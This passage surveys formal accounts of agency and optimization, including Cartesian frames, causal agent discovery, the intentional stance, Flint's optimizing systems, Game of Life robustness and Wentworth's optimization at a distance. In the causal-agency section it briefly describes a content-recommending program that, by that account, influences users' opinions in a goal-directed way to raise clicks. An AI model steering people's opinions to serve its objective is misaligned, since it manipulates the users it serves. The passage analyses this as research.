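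Whether two options differ depends on how finely the worlds are described. "Cartesian Frames" (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a coarser description by a function $p$ from the detailed worlds $W$ to a smaller set $V$, and replaces every entry $w$ in the table of options and environments with $p(w)$. It then merges identical rows, because two options that give the same result in every environment are the same act for the agent, and also merges identical columns.

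In one example, an agent can either ask for chocolate or not, and its environment contains only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. The agent's two choices are the rows of a table, and the four environments are the columns. The agent enjoys both fruits equally and chocolate more. If the table records only how much the agent enjoys its snack, the columns that differ only in the kind of fruit become identical, and merging them leaves two rows and two columns.

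### A digit on a whiteboard

The same operations show how a later event can remove a choice. Suppose an agent writes 0 or 1 on a whiteboard in the morning, and a cleaner may or may not wipe the board that evening. There are four detailed worlds, one for each combination of the digit written and whether the board is wiped. The next table describes them in two coarser ways, one using only what is on the board at noon and the other using only what is on it at night.

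| | Noon, cleaner will stay away | Noon, cleaner will come | Night, cleaner stayed away | Night, cleaner came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Blank |
| Write 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Blank |

The cleaner has made no difference by noon, so the two noon columns merge. The rows remain distinct, and the agent controls whether the board reads 0.

At night the rows still differ, because the digit survives if the cleaner stays away. But both rows contain a blank board, so the agent controls nothing about the board then, as in the meteor example. It can still ensure that the board does not read 1 by writing 0.

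Now suppose the cleaner always comes. Garrabrant and colleagues would represent this assumption by deleting the columns in which the cleaner stays away. Both rows of the night table then contain only a blank board, so they merge, leaving the agent with one option and therefore no choice. Under the same assumption, the agent still has two options at noon that day.

The agent's influence therefore depends on the description used and the time. If a colleague copies the digit into a notebook at lunch, a description of the whole office at night has two distinct rows again, although a description of the board alone still has one.

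This makes the capacity reading of the persistence requirement precise by requiring that at least two rows still differ when the table describes only the surroundings at the later time. This reading needs no baseline, because the table compares every option with every other. The table doesn't specify which option the agent takes, so it can't express the actual-effect reading without more information. For the return-effect reading, the entries would have to describe what the agent senses later. If the agent goes home at ten and hears nothing more about the board, the rows of that table are identical, however long the digit stays on the board.

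Cartesian frames don't impose any of these requirements. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* includes a bystander who has only one option and can't change anything, but still occupies the agent's place in a frame. The bystander can even observe everything in Garrabrant's sense, because it has no choices to make conditional on anything.

The boundary also affects what an agent can do. Suppose the writer and the cleaner form a team, so that the cleaner's choice moves from the columns to the rows. The night table now has one column and four rows. The two rows that end in a blank board merge, leaving three options that each ensure a different result. The team controls the board at night, while the writer alone controls nothing about it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this operation internalizing and the writer a subagent of the team.

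Frames contain no probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to later work, so a cleaner who comes one night in a million removes the writer's control as completely as one who comes most nights. The framework also takes the agent's freedom to choose as given. Swapping the rows and columns of any frame produces another valid frame, so the weather can be the agent and the person with the umbrella its environment. One could also give two rows to a boulder that might roll into either of two valleys. To distinguish the writer from the boulder, one needs to know something about why each does what it does.

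### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. They illustrate this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. No other rock would reduce the flow of water more, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

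The main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. Its final position is $X$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise, and the mouse's utility $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

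If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If it goes left, its chance is 0.3. If someone changes $q$ to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, these two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25, because then it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

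Kenton and colleagues represent such changes with a mechanised causal graph. It has an ordinary variable for each thing that happens ($D$, $X$ and $U$) and a mechanism variable for how each of these depends on its causes. The mechanism $\tilde{X}$ describes the ice, $\tilde{U}$ describes where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly influences the second. Arrows run from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$. Arrows also run from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$, because the mouse's rule changes when the ice or the cheese's usual location changes.

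An experimenter can discover these arrows by changing one variable at a time. To check for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, the experimenter holds all the other variables $Y$ at fixed values $y$, sets $W$ to two different values, and sees whether $V$ changes:

$$P(V \mid \mathrm{do}(Y=y,\ W=w)) \neq P(V \mid \mathrm{do}(Y=y,\ W=w'))$$

The symbol "do" means the experimenter sets the variables rather than merely observing them. If the inequality holds for at least one choice of values, there is an arrow.

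The mouse must also be able to find out about a change in a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues suggest running many trials, keeping the new ice or cheese probabilities in every trial, and recording the mouse's rule once the mouse has stopped learning. A change to an ordinary variable affects only a single trial after learning has stopped, so the mouse can't adapt its rule to that change.

### Finding the decision and the goal

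An arrow between mechanisms doesn't yet reveal what the mouse wants. It adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting causal links. They call an arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ terminal if

1. $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter stops $W$ from affecting anything further along, and
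2. $\tilde{V}$ no longer responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter stops $V$ from affecting anything further along.

The arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule is not terminal because it fails condition 1. If the mouse were equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to adapt to the ice. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule is terminal because it meets both conditions. It meets condition 1 because nothing in the model comes after $U$. It meets condition 2 because the mouse would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese is if somebody carried the mouse to a square regardless of its choice.

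The procedure then labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads to its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads from its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. For the mouse, it correctly identifies $D$ as the decision, $U$ as the utility and $X$ as neither.

These tests also help to distinguish the effects a system aims at from those it merely has. The night watchman, for example, doesn't aim to warm his chair, since he would sit there even if it stayed cold. Kenton and colleagues apply the tests to a program that recommends content so as to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Developers usually build these models from records of how people have behaved, so if people started reacting differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the program's policy. Kenton and colleagues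 take this as a sign that the program influences opinions in a goal-directed way. Earlier work had concluded that such a program has no incentive to change people's opinions, because its reward depends on the model rather than on the people.

A thermostat by itself fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch that device on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count a machine learning training process as an agent if it produces different policies in different environments, but generally not a finished policy that no longer learns.

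### The kind of effect this definition needs

Under this procedure, a variable is a decision only if the system stops adapting when the variable loses its effects. It must therefore be possible for the variable to affect the utility. But the experimenter may change the surroundings to make this possible, so the agent need not be able to affect anything it values in its actual surroundings.

Suppose the person at the whiteboard wins a prize if the board reads 1 at night, and the cleaner always comes. What she writes affects neither the board at night nor the prize. Yet if an experimenter told her that the cleaner was on holiday, she would write 1, or 0 if the prize were for a 0 instead. The procedure therefore identifies her writing as a decision. A single Cartesian frame describes the consequences of her options in a given set of possible environments, whereas the procedure compares what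 she would do under several different tables.

The causal definition thus requires less than the capacity reading, which concerns what an agent could do in its actual surroundings. It also gives a more natural result for the paralysed person who can still do sums. If they would choose different thoughts when a brain scanner made their thoughts move a cursor, they are an agent even without the scanner. The procedure also allows the utility to lie inside the agent's body, so the utility could be getting the right answer to a sum.

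The definition does not require an effect to last for any particular length of time. The mouse's utility depends on reaching the cheese, and the grid can be reset before each trial. In the experiment with repeated trials, only the change that learning makes in the mouse has to last.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on this definition. The word "functional" means that the definition concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

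### Limits of the causal test

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. When several rules are equally good, the agent must choose among them in a fixed order, so that it doesn't switch for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any possible way. Nobody could carry out all these experiments on a real mouse, let alone a government, although they may be feasible in software.

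Another assumption is that every decision can affect its agent's utility along some causal path. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which one player's choice affects only the other player's utility. The procedure fails to identify the first player's choice as a decision. That player might still gain by adopting a rule that changes how the other player behaves, but the assumptions rule out this strategy. The procedure also merges agents that share a utility, such as a robot and the person it helps when both want exactly the same outcome.

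The result also depends on which variables the model includes. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Kenton and colleagues accept this as a form of frame dependence.

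*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) goes further. It observes that the mouse's problem can be written with or without separate mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them, although the two models are essentially the same. It also objects that the procedure assumes some variables represent utilities, and that it gives a yes or no answer where a measure of degree would be better. Neither of these last two objections affects the whiteboard case, since the prize is an obvious utility and the writer adapts fully. The dependence on mechanism variables is more serious, because the procedure relies on them to represent what would happen if actions had different consequences.

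### Judging a system by what it does

Sometimes an observer can record a system's behaviour but cannot change its surroundings. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to decide from such a record whether the system is better described as an agent or as a "device", something that simply reacts to its inputs. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett, who argued that people explain some things by their physical workings and others by their beliefs and desires, depending on which explanation is more useful.

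A device in this scheme is a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, given the inputs and outputs so far. An agent is a goal, in the form of a utility function, together with a model of the environment and a tendency to choose the best action for that goal most of the time. Let $M_d$ be the probability that the whole collection of device descriptions assigns to the observed outputs, and $M_g$ the probability that the collection of agent descriptions assigns to them. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

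$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Each possible device chooses its move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. Each possible agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so the description with the lower number explains the path better.

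| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

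The straight path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times more probable under the agent description than under the device description. Neither description explains the random path well, and the device description is favored with a probability of only 0.92. The triangle that changes direction counts as an agent only because agents are allowed to change their goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent description's figure would have been 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device.

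The triangle changes only its own position and the balloons never move, so the triangle doesn't need to alter anything else in the maze to count as an agent. The effects that matter are those in the environment model, which the observer uses to calculate the best move for each goal. In the general version of the theory, utility is a function of the system's own inputs and outputs, so an outside effect can matter to the goal only if it reaches the system's inputs. This requirement resembles the return-effect reading, but it limits what a goal can be about, and the effect can be brief.

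Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. If a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, its behaviour is already so easy to describe that attributing a goal to it can't shorten the description. The method is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may misclassify something that is optimal by accident, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent.

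The two accounts also disagree about trained systems. Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device requires a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, so they consider it a strong candidate for agency. Under the causal definition, the network generally wouldn't be an agent after training, because it would keep playing the same way if the rules for winning changed. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

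Whether a system is classified as an agent or a device depends largely on which descriptions count as simple. If devices can be any computer program, one such program takes a goal and works out the best action for it. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, the length of that program, however long the record of behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing descriptions that take a long time to compute, but they don't test this in their experiments.

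### Goals that fit any behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that behaviour alone can establish little without such a preference for simplicity. They suppose that an observer knows a system's entire policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives, and tries to interpret the system as pursuing a goal in some environment.

This account uses a "teleo-environment", a set of imaginary surroundings that receives the system's actions, returns sensor values, and produces a success signal that the system can't see. An interpretation is permissible if the system's policy maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once. The teleo-environment then represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it supposedly wants.

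Every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, every policy is equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask when a policy can be the only optimal one for some teleo-environment. They find that this is possible exactly when the policy is deterministic, and the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the formal treatment. A policy that involves chance cannot be the only optimal one because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, which are also optimal if the mixture is. For any deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it makes success permanently impossible.

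A relay that closes whenever someone presses a button is therefore the ideal agent for a world in which failing to close would ruin everything. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because optimal pursuit of a goal produces no distinctive behaviour by which an observer could recognize agents. They doubt that interpreting a real system this way would ever be useful, but admit that they can't yet use their theory to tell which interpretations are better. They suspect that this depends on the limits on a system's memory and other resources. Orseau and colleagues can already partly address the problem by giving complicated goals a low initial probability, but the result depends on which probabilities the observer chooses.

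Actual effects have no role in this theory, which considers only the effects a system's actions would have in an imaginary environment. McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave out the system's true environment, because the system might believe it is somewhere quite different. If someone cuts the wire between a thermostat and its boiler, the thermostat's policy stays the same, and so do all the goals and beliefs that fit it.

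Even there, the effect need not last. Success has to occur at only one time step, and everything could return to its earlier state immediately afterwards. An observer who wants to attribute the goal of a more lasting effect can include the duration in the definition of success, for instance by requiring that a room has stayed warm for a year.

Under this definition of success, an observer can also attribute beliefs to a system that don't match the actual odds. In one of McGregor and colleagues' examples, a system has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where action B would bring its first. The system can't tell X from Y. Because only one success matters, it should always choose B, which guarantees at least one. An observer can therefore interpret the system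 as certain that it is in Y, although it is in X nine times out of ten. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the beliefs attributed to a system as though it had learned that it had not yet succeeded. This holds for systems with unlimited resources and for some with limited resources.

The behaviour-based accounts can give different answers when a system's outputs have no consequences. Suppose someone feeds a trained Go network positions from recorded games and discards its moves. Its policy is unchanged, so McGregor and colleagues could still interpret it as trying to win. For Orseau and colleagues, the answer depends on the observer's model of the environment. Under a correct model, no move can affect the game, so the goal of winning favours no move over another and predicts the network's moves no better than chance. If the observer instead supposes that the network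 believes the games are real, the same goal explains its moves as well as before.

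## Agency as steering the surroundings into a lasting state

Another way to identify agency is by the state a system ends up in. People building a house usually finish with a house, even if a storm knocks down a wall halfway through, whereas the heap a landslide leaves depends on how the rocks happen to fall. *The Ground of Optimization* (Flint, 2020) bases a definition on this difference. Because the definition depends on the final state, it comes closer to a persistence requirement than the causal and behavioural accounts do.

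### Optimizing systems

Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, even if something disturbs it on the way. He calls the small set the target configuration set and the larger one the basin of attraction. The system's robustness is the number of ways one can disturb it without changing where it is heading, and the size of the disturbances it can absorb.

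Flint's simplest example is a ball in a valley. The ball can start anywhere in the valley (the basin) and ends up at the bottom (the target). It still gets there if someone pushes it sideways, but not if someone turns it into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree.

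A thermostat fits the definition too, provided the system includes the heater and the room. On a cold day the target might be any temperature between 19 and 21 degrees. The basin includes much colder rooms, which the heater warms, and much hotter ones, which the weather cools. The temperature recovers if someone opens a window for ten minutes, but not if someone cuts the wire to the heater.

For the house, Flint imagines sealing the builders in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the contents of the chamber tend towards a configuration that includes the house in the blueprint. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. If somebody scrambles the atoms thoroughly enough, there are no builders left and no house appears.

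It is easy to overestimate a basin. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replacing it with

$$x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2-2)$$

which moves the guess downhill on the curve $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone changes the guess while the program is running, later steps pull it back. Flint says that any starting number will do, but this isn't true of the code he prints. Starting from −1, it approaches minus the square root of two. Starting from 0, it stops at once because the curve is flat there, and starting from 100, each guess is wildly further off than the one before.

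### Staying put and coming back

A lasting result isn't enough to make something an optimizing system. A bottle cap can keep water in a bottle for years, but Flint excludes it because the water only stays where it already was. If a molecule gets outside, nothing brings it back. Billiard balls always come to rest eventually, but if someone nudges one while they are moving, they come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite knocked into a new orbit stays in the new one. (Elsewhere in the essay Flint gives a satellite as an example of a system that loops through its target configurations, which is hard to square with this verdict.)

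The night watchman is a better example than the bottle cap. If a thief carried a crate into the yard, the watchman would get it back, so the basin includes configurations in which the crate is outside. The warehouse and watchman together are an optimizing system even in a year when no thief comes and the watchman has no effect on the stock, because the definition depends on how the system would respond to a disturbance.

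The definition requires some persistence. The target lies inside the basin, so a system knocked out of its target should return to it. But no system does this forever. The builders in the sealed chamber eventually run out of food, and after a very long time the house decays into a uniform gas. Flint admits that no system strictly meets the definition. He suggests either assuming an outside power supply or saying that a system tends towards its target "up to time T". Since he doesn't fix T, a family building a sandcastle counts as an optimizing system if T is set before the tide comes in.

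The result also doesn't have to be in the agent's surroundings. The square root is in the computer's own memory, and in Flint's other main example, a tree, the target state is the full-grown tree itself.

### Why the definition needs no boundary

Flint applies his definition to the whole system, so nobody has to decide which part is the agent. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is clearly the part that optimizes and the vase is the part being optimized. But no single part of a tree optimizes the rest, even though the tree keeps growing after someone removes a branch and can even grow a new trunk from the stump. Its DNA doesn't qualify, because a strand of DNA can do nothing without the cell around it, and damaging the DNA in a few cells makes little difference to the tree.

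Daniel Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer of their income, since someone without a liver earns nothing. Flint replies that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is doing the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

Flint's definition of an optimizing system doesn't require a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, but without one we can't say which later events are the agent's effects on something else. Flint doesn't claim that every optimizing system is, or contains, an agent. He counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, and in discussion he accepted that a black hole swallowing the middle of a galaxy would also be an optimizing system. He agreed that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

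*Defining optimization*, a set of notes on the same problem, calls such cases "boring optimization", because people are usually interested in surprising or impressive optimization. A review posted under Flint's essay proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball can reach the bottom of one valley. The reviewer also points out that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, since a disturbed system that is still in the basin still tends towards the target by definition.

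A fixed target set doesn't suit some goals well. A reader asked about someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, and so never reaches a state where nothing is left to do. Ranking all states from worse to better would cover this case, but Flint worried that every system's behaviour fits some ranking. McGregor and colleagues found the same problem with goals.

### Robustness in the Game of Life

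Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, give exact versions of Flint's terms. Their agent is a finite pattern $p$ of black cells. Its context $c$ is another pattern, into which they insert the agent, replacing whatever was in that part of the grid and in a margin one cell wide around it. Let $c(p)$ be the resulting grid, $F$ one step of Life's rule, and $P$ a set of grids that share some property. The agent is robust for $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if

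$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ there is an } n \geq 0 \text{ such that } F^n(c(p)) \in P$$

The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. Krakovna and Kumar need a boundary between the agent and its surroundings so that they can ask what the same agent would do somewhere else. They need it only at the start, because once the agent is in place, the grid is a single pattern that follows a single rule.

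One of Krakovna and Kumar's examples is the eater, a small pattern that destroys gliders that run into it. A grid that contains only an eater and gliders heading towards it will eventually contain only the eater. A glider that met nothing would travel forever, so the eater has a permanent effect on its surroundings.

The definition doesn't require this permanence, however. Krakovna and Kumar say that a grid achieves a property if it has the property at some step, and fixes the property if it has it at every step from some point on. Robustness requires only that the grid achieve the property. They note that the two are equivalent for any property that can't be lost once the grid has it, and that one can turn any property into one of these by adding all the states that follow from it. But that enlarges the target without making the result last longer. If a pattern draws a face that crumbles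 one step later, the enlarged property is "a face, or the remains of one", which stays true however little of the face remains.

Another problem is that the definition has no baseline. An isolated black cell dies on the next step whatever else is on the grid. If someone adds a few isolated cells far away from a two-by-two block, the grid soon contains only the block again, although the block did nothing to cause this. Krakovna and Kumar realized that by this standard every finite pattern is an optimizing system. As a possible remedy, a reader of Flint's essay had already suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to the surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for the task's target. The block would then fail, because the isolated cells die whether or not it is there. This change makes the account about effects, with the surroundings without the object as the baseline.

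### Changing the target

Flint also considers retargetability, which is whether a microscopic change to a system would give it a different target. Changing a few memory cells in a robot can make it move a vase to a different room, but no microscopic change to a ball makes it roll to a different valley. Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern retargetable for a set of goals if a small change to the pattern can make it robust for any one of those goals in the same contexts. For example, rotating a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can direct the stream into any quarter of the grid.

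Retargetability resembles the capacity reading of the persistence requirement because both concern several possible results. With retargetability, however, someone else may have to make the change. The gun can't rotate itself, so it doesn't choose where it fires, just as the boulder doesn't choose which valley it rolls into.

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that a pattern can't easily be both robust and retargetable. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, something in its surroundings might make that change. A computer built inside Life will calculate a different answer if someone writes a different number on its input tape, but a stray glider might also alter the tape.

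### The control question

In 2021 Flint asked how much of a world a small pattern could determine. Flint's example is a Game of Life grid of $10^{30}$ by $10^{30}$ cells. A designer chooses the starting colours in a corner square of $10^{20}$ by $10^{20}$ cells, which is one part in $10^{20}$ of the area. The other cells start at random, and the designer doesn't see them beforehand. Can the designer fill the corner so that the whole grid looks like a smiley face after $10^{60}$ steps?

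No pattern can produce the smiley face for every possible setting of the other cells. A reader pointed out that the opposite corner might contain a copy of the designer's pattern, rotated by 180 degrees, with nothing in between. The grid would then look the same upside down at every later step, so it could never form a smiley face. Flint therefore changed the question to require success in at least 99 per cent of settings, though he suggests 1 per cent in an appendix. He also requires only a close resemblance to the face, partly because some Life patterns cannot arise from any earlier state.

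Rival designs are unlikely to arise by chance. A particular pattern of $n$ cells has a probability of $2^{-n}$ of appearing at any given place, so we can expect to find it somewhere on a grid of $10^{60}$ cells only if $n$ is less than about 199. That is roughly a 14 by 14 box, which is almost certainly too small for a clever design.

The more serious obstacle is debris. People who build Life patterns as a hobby agreed that the random region would soon settle into "ash", a scattering of small patterns that stay still or oscillate. To draw the face, the designer's pattern would have to clear the ash away, and at first nobody knew how to do this or whether it was possible. One hobbyist had tried firing gliders slowly into a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it created and so cut a path, but this failed. After further experiments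 in October 2021, another hobbyist wrote that a machine for clearing ash looked much more likely than it had a year earlier, though not entirely proven, and that it might be reliable enough for a very slow face-building machine to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Nobody in the discussion reported having built the whole machine.

Even a finished machine would not show that the same thing is possible under our own physics. Clearing ash requires different Life grids to turn into the same grid, which cannot happen under a reversible law. With the designer's corner held fixed, there are $2^{10^{60}-10^{40}}$ ways to fill the rest, and a reversible law would turn each into a different final grid. Fewer than $2^{0.47 \times 10^{60}}$ grids resemble the face, even if a tenth of the cells may be the wrong colour, so the design would fail for almost every random setting. A reader concluded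 more generally that such control is possible in a reversible world only in special surroundings, such as mostly empty ones.

### The AI hypothesis

Flint thought one way to control the grid might be to build an AI in the corner, with sensors, a model of the grid and the goal of producing the face. This led him to his AI hypothesis, which holds that any physical pattern that eventually controls a region much larger than the one it started in does so "by means of perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". To exclude exploding stars, which also affect large regions, he requires that the pattern be able to arrange matter into any simple shape.

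This hypothesis is separate from the claim that control is possible. If no pattern can control the grid, the hypothesis is true of Life because there is no counterexample. It is false if a pattern can control the grid without anything like perception or thought, even though control is then possible.

A reader who had worked on Life debris argued for this last possibility. Since the debris looks much the same everywhere, one strategy should work across the whole grid. Finding that strategy might take great intelligence, but the designer could then build it into the pattern, which would carry it out mechanically. The reader called the ingenuity of the design "outer intelligence" and the pattern's own ability to deal with new situations "inner intelligence", and argued that only outer intelligence would have to be high.

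Flint answered that matter in our universe is also spread roughly evenly, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. If Life is different, he wanted to know why. If simple machines can rearrange our universe too, he said, he would rather study them than intelligence. The reader replied that our universe is uniform only on the largest scales, and that a machine has to be intelligent to cope with the variety on smaller ones, such as stars, planets and raindrops.

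The reader's argument is stronger in the case of Life. The ash-clearing machine that hobbyists were working towards would presumably be a fixed mechanism of this kind. Another reader observed that the designer knows the rules and the type of randomness in advance, so the pattern has nothing to learn. Filling the rest of the grid with more varied structures would test the hypothesis better.

Flint also suggests that if the hypothesis is true, one could define AI by influence, as a pattern that starts small but largely determines the eventual shape of a much larger region. This would be a very strong persistence requirement. When someone pointed out that trees and bacteria have also reshaped the Earth, Flint agreed that they don't differ in kind from humans or future AIs in this respect, but he thought that rocks, armchairs, the Mars rover Opportunity and the driverless cars of the time do.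 However, a driverless car senses the road and steers towards a destination, while a tree arguably has no destination. Another reader noted that someone could build a very intelligent AI that doesn't aim to affect the future much. Influence is therefore a poor way to distinguish agents from other things, though it may well be what matters most about powerful systems, as Flint believes.

### Optimization at a distance

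Wentworth (2022), in *Optimization at a Distance*, keeps the boundary between agent and surroundings but tries to make its exact position unimportant. He begins with three difficulties with this boundary. Air molecules bump into a person's hair, but few people would call these collisions actions. A driver may think of the car as part of herself. And anyone can draw a boundary around a rock and say the rock "wants" to do whatever it does.

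His solution is to count something as an agent only if it optimizes things far away from itself. Two parts of the world are far apart if many layers of causes lie between them. Someone planning a party acts now to influence an event next week, and the layers can be the states of the world at each moment in between. Distant things affect each other only through information that survives every layer, according to the Telephone Theorem. Wentworth therefore defines the agent's actions as the surviving information that flows out of it and its observations as the surviving information that flows in. Most of the collisions with hair then count as neither, and it makes little difference whether one draws the boundary at the driver's skin or at the car's bumper.

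Here lasting influence is part of what an action is. But since the theorem describes an infinite limit, it doesn't say how much has to survive until next week's party. Wentworth also considers the objection that any distant goal is equivalent to a nearby one, because one can assign each action $A$ the expected value of the distant result $X$:

$$u'(A) = \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(A)]$$

He answers that every distant goal has a nearby equivalent, but a nearby goal need not have a distant one. He acknowledges that he hasn't yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't.

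A reader objected that bacteria swim towards food and eat what is right beside them. Wentworth replied that a bacterium is optimizing its own future state, which is far away in time from its present decision. The bacterium then still counts as an agent, but the distant thing being optimized can be the agent itself, so an agent need not have a lasting effect on its surroundings. Another reader asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to it. Wentworth said that he probably wouldn't care about such an agent, which would "hang out in its tiny corner of the universe". That may be a reason not to study it, but it could still be an agent.

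Wentworth later proved a limit on this kind of steering. He compares the probabilities of various results when the agent acts with their probabilities under some reference, such as random action. If shaking a box confines a marble to 4 of 16 equally likely slots, that is two bits of optimization, because it halves the possibilities twice. For layer $M_i$ the general measure is

$$D_i = \sum_m P(M_i{=}m \mid \mathrm{opt}) \log_2 \frac{P(M_i{=}m \mid \mathrm{opt})}{P(M_i{=}m \mid \mathrm{ref})}$$

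where "opt" means that the agent acts and "ref" is the reference. Wentworth works out this quantity for two neighbouring layers taken together. Since the same physics leads from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$ in both cases, the second layer adds nothing and the total is $D_i$. Counted in the other order, the total is $D_{i+1}$ plus a quantity that can't be negative. So $D_{i+1} \leq D_i$, and the agent's influence on distant things can never exceed, in bits, its influence on its own immediate outputs.

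This measure can detect effects that mutual information misses. A caretaker who switches on a lamp every evening shares no information with it, but has one bit of influence if the reference is a lamp equally likely to be on or off. If the reference is a lamp certain to be off, the influence is infinite, so the measure depends heavily on the choice of reference. It also doesn't measure how large or durable an effect is. A reader pointed out that a few lines of code might be enough to start a superintelligence that transforms the world. The reply was that so few bits would give the sender little control over what the world became.

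### Agents that fail

All these accounts define a system by results it reliably brings about, which makes it hard for them to cover a system that tries and fails. A builder stranded on an island without timber may plan a house, build it from driftwood and start again each time it collapses. The island and builder together have no tendency to end up with a house, so by Flint's definition they are not an optimizing system with that target. Krakovna and Kumar's version is less strict, because it can include contexts with plenty of timber, where the same builder would succeed. Kenton and colleagues similarly test what an agent would do if its actions had different consequences.

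Some people would fail to reach their goal in every context. A man who spends his life trying to build a perpetual motion machine senses, acts and pursues a goal, but he could not succeed in any surroundings that obey the laws of physics. Adam Shimi made a related objection in the discussion of *Optimization at a Distance*. He argued that telling a person from a rock is easy, and that the difficult cases are agents so incompetent that they don't seem to pursue a goal unless one already knows how they work inside.

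The inventor does bring about some results reliably. If someone knocks the wheels and weights off his bench, he puts them back as his drawing shows, so he and his workshop are an optimizing system whose target is the assembled machine. An observer could call him an agent for this reason, but would be attributing to him a goal he has already achieved and overlooking the one he is still working towards.

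## Actions as physical traces

In *Agency in Physics* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli describes an action as a trace that an agent leaves on the world, just as a memory is a trace that the world leaves on a brain or a photograph. A footprint can be seen both ways, as a record of a walk and as something the walker did to the beach. Since a trace has to last long enough for someone to find it, this account may be a source of the persistence requirement.

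### Ignoring physical links

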